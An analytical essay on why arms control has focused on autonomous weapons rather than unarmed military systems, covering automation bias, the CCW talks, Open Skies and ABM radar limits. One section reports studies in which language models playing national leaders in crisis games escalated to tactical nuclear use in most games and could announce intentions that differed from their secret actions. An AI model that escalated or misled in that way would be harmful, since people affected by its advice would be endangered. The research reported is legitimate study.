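In a 1999 experiment, the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues asked students to monitor a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed something, those students often missed it too, and some followed its wrong advice even though reliable instruments contradicted it. Students without the aid did better in these cases. The participants were not trained officers, and their mistakes had no real consequences.

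During the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. A Pentagon review found that the system was too automatic and that its crews had learned to trust it. Patriot is a weapon, but the error began when its software misidentified an aircraft, and unarmed surveillance software could make the same mistake.

People can also make mistakes by ignoring a machine that is right. When the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the ship's computers had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but members of the crew reported it descending towards them. Officers need to know when software is likely to fail, as Petrov did, because training them to distrust it would not have helped on the *Vincennes*.

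Faster software can make errors harder to catch by giving each person more reports to check. Suppose an analyst has five hours to check reports and one in ten is wrong. With 30 reports, the analyst spends ten minutes on each and catches two of the three errors. If software produces 150 reports at the same error rate, the analyst has two minutes for each and might catch only 5 of the 15 errors. Ten wrong reports then reach the commander instead of one, even though a person still approves every report.

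The commander could hire more analysts, check only the reports that matter most, or accept fewer reports. Each option would reduce the speed or savings that made the software attractive.

### Language models as players

Researchers have also let language models play the leaders. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises. In each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the intention. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a side's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that side knew the escalation was not deliberate.

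*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports that at least one model used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model ever chose to give way or withdraw, although some reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline and 75% of those with one, while Claude won all of its games without a deadline and a third of those with one. Payne also describes a model that seemed passive in open-ended games but was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant it would lose. These results are relevant to tempo, but the deadlines were part of the games' scenarios and did not give the models less time to compute.

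League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, got a different result. Their models played two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. In the first version, the states made nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, one state received extra tactical nuclear weapons, and both still found a way out of the crisis. The models used nuclear weapons only in the third version, when League and Dawson told the state with the extra weapons to settle the dispute on its own terms.

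They suggest that a game's objectives, rather than the models' dispositions, may cause the escalation. But they ran each version only a few times. They also let the models write their own moves, while Payne's models chose from a list, and they do not know which difference mattered.

Models can also repeat history instead of reasoning. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened. Running a game many times with the same model does not correct this bias, because every run shares it.

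AI models can also play less aggressively than people. In a Taiwan crisis game described in the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), a council of human players took more aggressive steps than an AI council. China backed down against the humans but invaded Taiwan when it faced the AI. This was only one exercise, but it suggests that a cautious AI adviser does not necessarily make a crisis safer.

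These games have little bearing on surveillance software. A program that labels vehicles in drone footage typically errs by labelling a truck as a missile launcher, and it does not choose between surrender and war. The games are more relevant to planning software. If League and Dawson are right about objectives, staff who ask a model how to win a dispute may get more dangerous options than staff who ask how to end it.

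The games also leave out the person who reads the advice, so they cannot measure automation bias. Researchers could measure it by giving officers a mix of good and bad advice from software, varying how long they have to check it, and counting how many of the bad recommendations they accept.

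## Why arms control concentrates on weapons

The main international talks on military autonomy take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 members that restricts specific weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers. The talks do not cover surveillance drones or planning software.

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held three informal meetings on autonomous weapons between 2014 and 2016, then set up a standing group of government experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The convention's *Final report* (2025) gives the group's latest mandate, which was to draft elements of a possible agreement on "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems". An unarmed machine fell outside that mandate unless someone could show that it was part of a weapon.

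Unarmed uses came up on the margins of the group's talks. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a lunchtime event run by two civil society organisations during the group's final session in September 2026, with a title that included "Military AI Beyond Weapons".

### What the talks and the Pentagon's directive produced

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without a human operator intervening. At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair said the report also requires human judgment and control, measures to reduce risk, and accountability.

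Russia and the United States weakened the text, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The final version no longer mentions design, development, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The last four matter just as much in a surveillance boat that has lost its communications link, so a stronger text on weapons might have given navies a useful model for their unarmed craft.

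At the convention's Review Conference, held from 16 to 21 November 2026, seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed starting negotiations on a treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night from the point of view of an advocacy group that wanted a treaty. Russia rejected the word "negotiate", which was changed to "elaborate" at about 3:30 in the morning. A reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was also removed. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that states agreed to elaborate an instrument by 2028 without committing themselves to binding rules. Nothing in either account suggests that the subject has widened beyond weapons.

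The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons has a similar boundary. It covers armed platforms even when a person steers them, but excludes unarmed platforms, mines and unguided munitions. Coverage therefore depends on whether a platform is armed, not on how much it decides for itself. The directive requires realistic testing and designs that let people exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force, and some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials. An autonomous tanker goes through the Navy's ordinary tests but not this process.

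A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (DefenseScoop, 2026) describes the order as part of a push to adopt AI faster. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego objected that a rushed revision could shorten testing or limit commanders' judgment (Gallego, 2026). The update was still pending in July, and the public argument has been about how strict the rules for weapons should be. CSIS wants the revision to cover the software that links sensors to weapons. This would bring in some unarmed systems, but only where they help find a target.

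### Force and legal responsibility

The simplest explanation for arms control's focus on weapons is that weapons kill people. The laws of war regulate attacks, so lawyers already have tests for whether an attack distinguishes soldiers from civilians and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. A program that chooses whom to kill also raises the question of who is responsible if it chooses wrongly, which has no equivalent for a drone that photographs a coastline.

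The Geneva talks concentrate on weapons because the convention they are held under exists to limit suffering in war, but that does not explain why arms control as a whole should. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), defined the field as military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, less destructive, or cheaper to prepare for. An agreement that prevents a collision between a destroyer and a drone boat fits that definition.

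A state's responsibility does not depend on whether it used force. If a government's pilotless aircraft crosses a border without permission, the government has broken a rule even if the aircraft carries only a camera. The law on unarmed craft is less developed in practice because a victim state can usually settle for a protest.

### Whether weapons are easier to define

A missile is easy to identify, whereas "unarmed military autonomy" covers everything from supply drones to photo-sorting software. A treaty on all of it would need to define a very broad category.

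However, more than ten years of talks have not produced a clear boundary for autonomous weapons either. The expert group's *Rolling Text* (2025) described them as a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and components, but the adopted version drops those words. The international lawyer Aurel Sari explains the difference in EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), using the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The station is not functionally integrated with the battery, because the battery can fire without the data, but the two might still be "operating together".

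Sari thinks the new wording could have large consequences for networks in which any of several sensors may find the target. The components that make up the weapon could change from one attack to the next, and a sensor might count as part of it only because it is capable of contributing. States might then have to review surveillance equipment under Article 36. The group's chair said the new phrase means the same as the old one, so it is unclear whether governments intended these consequences.

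A literal reading might also exclude a system that could destroy only uncrewed aircraft, because destroying them would not cause loss of life. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* attributes the difficulty to weapons that can operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous because of how the military has decided to use them.

Rules for unarmed craft could avoid much of this trouble by restricting behaviour instead of types of machine, as CNAS prefers.

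### Shared technology and hidden software

A military drone may carry the same camera, satellite link and navigation software as a drone that inspects pipelines. Restricting the technology would burden farmers, surveyors and film crews, and companies would lobby against it.

Arms control has dealt before with technology that has both military and civilian uses. Phosgene killed many soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 lets companies make it for peaceful purposes, but governments must declare the larger plants, and inspectors visit some of them. Export controls are a closer example. Under the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement dating from 1987, supplier states agreed to be especially reluctant to sell drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The list of controlled items explicitly includes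 reconnaissance drones. In 2020 the United States loosened its own interpretation for slower drones, partly to help its manufacturers compete.

These examples show that governments can regulate technology that also has civilian uses, but most states wanted to prevent the use of poison gas and the spread of missiles. Few governments want to prevent surveillance, since nearly all do it. This lack of a common purpose is a bigger obstacle to regulation than the overlap with civilian products.

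Software also remains hard for a rival to check, and an inspection's findings could soon be out of date, because an update can change a boat's behaviour overnight.

Software is hard to inspect, which is a serious problem for any agreement on autonomy. But this cannot explain why diplomats concentrated on weapons, because the software in an autonomous weapon is just as hard to inspect as the software in an unarmed system. If anything, a state has more reason to hide how its weapons choose targets than how its supply boats avoid fishing vessels.

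### Campaigns, institutions and safety rules

Human Rights Watch published its first major report on "killer robots" in November 2012. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched publicly in April 2013, and the members of the CCW agreed that November to discuss the subject. Many of the people involved had worked on the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions, so they knew how to campaign against a weapon that maims civilians, and their supporters understood the issue at once. A campaign against ambiguous refuelling flights would be much harder to explain to the public.

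The choice of forum reinforced this focus on weapons. A treaty on particular weapons has no obvious place for rules about unarmed machines, and states send lawyers and disarmament specialists to its meetings rather than the naval officers who deal with dangerous encounters.

The Pentagon excluded "unarmed, unmanned platforms" from the first version of its directive on autonomy in weapon systems, issued two days after the 2012 Human Rights Watch report. Officials must have settled the scope before the campaign could have influenced them. Campaigners probably helped to keep governments' attention on weapons, but they and the officials had very different aims and drew the same boundary independently. Both groups seem to have thought autonomy was special because of the decision to kill.

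Many officials also assume that an unarmed machine is either harmless or a matter for safety regulators. This is reasonable for a delivery robot inside a base, but less so for a machine operating near another state's forces, because civilian safety rules often do not cover military activity. The IMO code and the Chicago Convention largely exclude military craft, and the European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. A navy can apply the same standards voluntarily, but an opponent has no right to ask whether it did.

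### Arms control's own need for surveillance

Another explanation is that arms control depends on unarmed surveillance. Governments that distrust each other will limit their missiles only if they can count each other's.

For years the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections, because Moscow regarded inspectors as spies and Washington would not rely on promises. Photographic satellites, which both had by the early 1960s, offered a way to check compliance without inspectors. On 26 May 1972, a day after their navies' agreement on incidents at sea, the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against missiles, and an interim agreement that froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles.

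Both documents contain the same three promises. Each side would check compliance with its own "national technical means of verification", would not interfere with the other side's means, and would not deliberately hide things to impede them. The phrase covered satellites, radars and listening posts without naming them. The United States did not officially admit that it had photographic reconnaissance satellites until 1978, when President Carter mentioned them in a speech.

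The negotiators also chose limits they could verify by satellite. A missile silo takes many months to build and cannot move, but a missile can be stored out of sight in a warehouse. The interim agreement therefore limited launchers, not missiles.

A simple calculation shows why this was sensible. Suppose cloud and bad timing leave a satellite with only a 30% chance of detecting illegal construction in any given month. If a silo takes a year to build, the chance of missing it every month is 0.7^12, or about 1.4%. The chance of missing a forbidden activity that lasts a single month is 70%. Slow, large projects are therefore much easier to limit than quick, small ones such as building drones.

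This history gave arms controllers a reason to treat unarmed surveillance as part of the solution. Restricting it could weaken the checks on much more dangerous weapons, and Schelling's argument that openness reassures a peaceful opponent was another reason to allow it.

But the promise not to interfere was narrow. It was meant to help verify a treaty and protected only surveillance that followed international law, so a spy plane inside Soviet airspace gained nothing from it. A drone that looks for missile submarines in order to follow them is not verifying a treaty, even if the same sensor could count submarines in port. States can protect verification without having to leave such a drone alone.

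The ban on interfering with verification satellites has also largely lapsed. Later nuclear treaties repeated it, most recently New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Since New START expired on 5 February 2026, the two countries have had no nuclear arms treaty that includes the ban.

### The Open Skies Treaty

The Open Skies Treaty shows that states can agree on detailed rules for unarmed surveillance while encouraging it. Members of NATO and the former Warsaw Pact signed it in 1992, and it came into force in 2002. It allowed each member to fly unarmed, crewed aircraft over the others' territory, up to an annual quota.

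A state that wanted to make a flight had to give at least 72 hours' notice. It then submitted a flight plan, which the host could refuse only on limited grounds such as safety. The host could inspect the aircraft and its sensors beforehand and put its own people on board. The sensors had to be of agreed types, and the cameras could show details no smaller than about 30 centimetres, which was enough to recognise a tank but much coarser than the best spy satellite images. Any member could buy copies of the pictures. The members completed more than 1,500 flights.

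These rules remove most of the doubts that an unannounced drone creates. The host knows who owns the aircraft, that it is unarmed, where it will go and what it can see. However, the treaty relies on a crew. An uncrewed aircraft would have no seat for the host's observers, so members would need another way to let the host monitor the flight, perhaps by sharing the operator's control station.

The United States withdrew from the Open Skies Treaty in November 2020, complaining that Russia had restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near its border with Georgia. Russia withdrew in December 2021. The treaty continued among the remaining members, most of them NATO allies, which have little need to reassure one another. Its rules were workable for nearly two decades, but they did not keep the United States and Russia in the treaty when the relationship it was meant to steady collapsed.

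### Radars, warning systems and troop movements

Arms control concentrates on weapons, but it can also regulate unarmed systems such as sensors. The ABM Treaty, for example, limited radars.

A radar that warns of incoming missiles may also be able to guide the interceptors that shoot them down. Large radars take years to build, but interceptors can be added fairly quickly, so a country with a network of these radars could have abandoned the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and deployed a missile defence before its opponent could respond. The treaty therefore allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, where they could give warning but would be easy to attack and poorly placed to defend the interior.

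An agreed statement attached to the treaty also restricted phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically. The limit applied to radars whose average power in watts, multiplied by antenna area in square metres, exceeded three million. The two sides exempted radars used to track objects in space or verify treaties, so even this restriction protected surveillance that served arms control.

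In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country's territory and face outward, but this one was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and did not face outward. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space. In 1989 it admitted the violation, and it later dismantled the radar. The rule did not prevent the violation, but satellite photographs could reveal it because the rule covered a radar's location and direction. The United States left the treaty in 2002.

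The radars mattered only because they might become part of a weapon system, so the case is weak support for regulating supply boats. It better supports limiting sensors that could expose an opponent's nuclear forces, because those sensors are dangerous for much the same reason.

In a separate 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference, where either could create a risk of nuclear war. The agreement dealt with the possibility that a sensor might fail or seem to be under attack, and did not limit any weapons.

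The Vienna Document, which European and North American states first agreed in 1990 and last updated in 2011, deals with movements of forces. It is politically rather than legally binding. States must normally give 42 days' notice of an exercise or concentration involving at least 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 other armoured vehicles or 250 large artillery pieces. At 13,000 troops they must also invite observers. A state worried by unusual military activity can demand an explanation within 48 hours. The document also provides for reporting and clarifying hazardous military incidents, which could plausibly include a stray drone.

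The notification thresholds for military exercises count soldiers and heavy weapons. An exercise with 8,000 troops and several thousand uncrewed supply vehicles would need no notice, although it might look far more like preparation for war than an exercise with 9,000 troops and no supplies, which would need notice. States can also declare a number just below a threshold. Russia and Belarus declared about 12,700 troops for their Zapad exercise in 2017, just under the 13,000 at which states must invite observers, and many Western governments thought the real number was much higher.

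The document's worst failure came in February 2022, when Ukraine asked Russia to explain its build-up near the border and Russia did not answer within the 48-hour deadline. Russia invaded less than two weeks later. The request could not stop a government that had decided to attack, though Ukraine and its partners did learn something from the lack of a reply. Agreements of this kind are better at clearing up misunderstandings than at preventing planned attacks.

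### Processes that reach unarmed uses

Since 2023 several international efforts have addressed military AI in general. The broadest is the Political Declaration that the United States launched in February 2023. In explaining it, the State Department gave intelligence analysis, decision aids and even payroll as examples of military AI. More than 50 countries have endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia have not.

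Its signatories commit to testing their systems for clearly defined uses, training staff to recognise the systems' limits and guard against automation bias, and having senior officials oversee high-consequence applications. They should also be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. An armed force that followed these commitments would have fewer of the accidents and misreadings that unarmed machines can cause, but the commitments are not legally binding and nobody checks whether signatories keep them.

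The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) bring together governments, companies and researchers. Their documents have become more detailed, but the United States and China, the two countries that matter most in the Pacific, have stopped endorsing them. Both endorsed the call to action from the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 countries endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" at the second, in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration, according to Reuters, and the United States and China did not. The declaration affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged risk assessments, testing and clear chains of command.

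The UN General Assembly, which has a wider membership than the CCW, adopted a resolution on military AI in December 2024. The resolution affirmed that international law applies throughout a system's life and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, with a focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. Russia and North Korea voted against it. A further resolution in December 2025 arranged three days of informal discussions in Geneva in 2026. States have committed to little beyond further talks, but this is the only global process that set out to cover what the CCW leaves aside.

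### Whether to widen the agenda

One argument for paying more attention to unarmed machines is that armed forces use them every day in peacetime, close to opponents, while autonomous weapons matter mostly once fighting has begun. A dangerous encounter can therefore happen long before any rule on weapons applies. Many useful measures, such as a lost-link signal or a phone number, are also cheap, and states have accepted rules on unarmed equipment and movements before, as in the radar limits and the Vienna Document.

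There is also a risk that surveillance systems come under weapons law by accident. If the new description of autonomous weapons covers sensors that might contribute to an attack, states will have to argue about those sensors anyway, under rules that were written to protect people from attack and do not address collisions or crisis stability.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have good reason to resist a wider agenda. The expert group had ten days of formal meetings a year. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations in September, but the conference still could not agree to negotiate. Austria had warned beforehand that another mandate only to discuss the issue would solve nothing. Adding surveillance, refuelling and logistics would give reluctant governments more to object to and more ways to use up the time until 2028.

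The consensus rule makes this worse. If each of the convention's 128 members had an independent 1% chance of blocking a proposal, it would pass about 28% of the time, and two separate proposals with the same odds would both pass only about 8% of the time. Real vetoes are not independent, and in November the resistance came mainly from Russia and the United States. Both operate large fleets of surveillance drones, so there is no reason to expect them to be more flexible about those drones.

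Broad principles could also become a substitute for a treaty. Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and that states should decide for themselves how to control autonomous weapons. A government with that view can endorse general language about responsibility without giving anything up, then cite it as proof that the issue is already being dealt with.

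These objections are strong against adding unarmed systems to the CCW talks but much weaker against handling those systems elsewhere, because the officers who negotiate encounter rules are mostly not the diplomats who negotiate weapons treaties. The United States and China held maritime talks in Shanghai in the same week as the Geneva conference, and extending their rules to uncrewed craft would have needed the agreement of two governments instead of 128.
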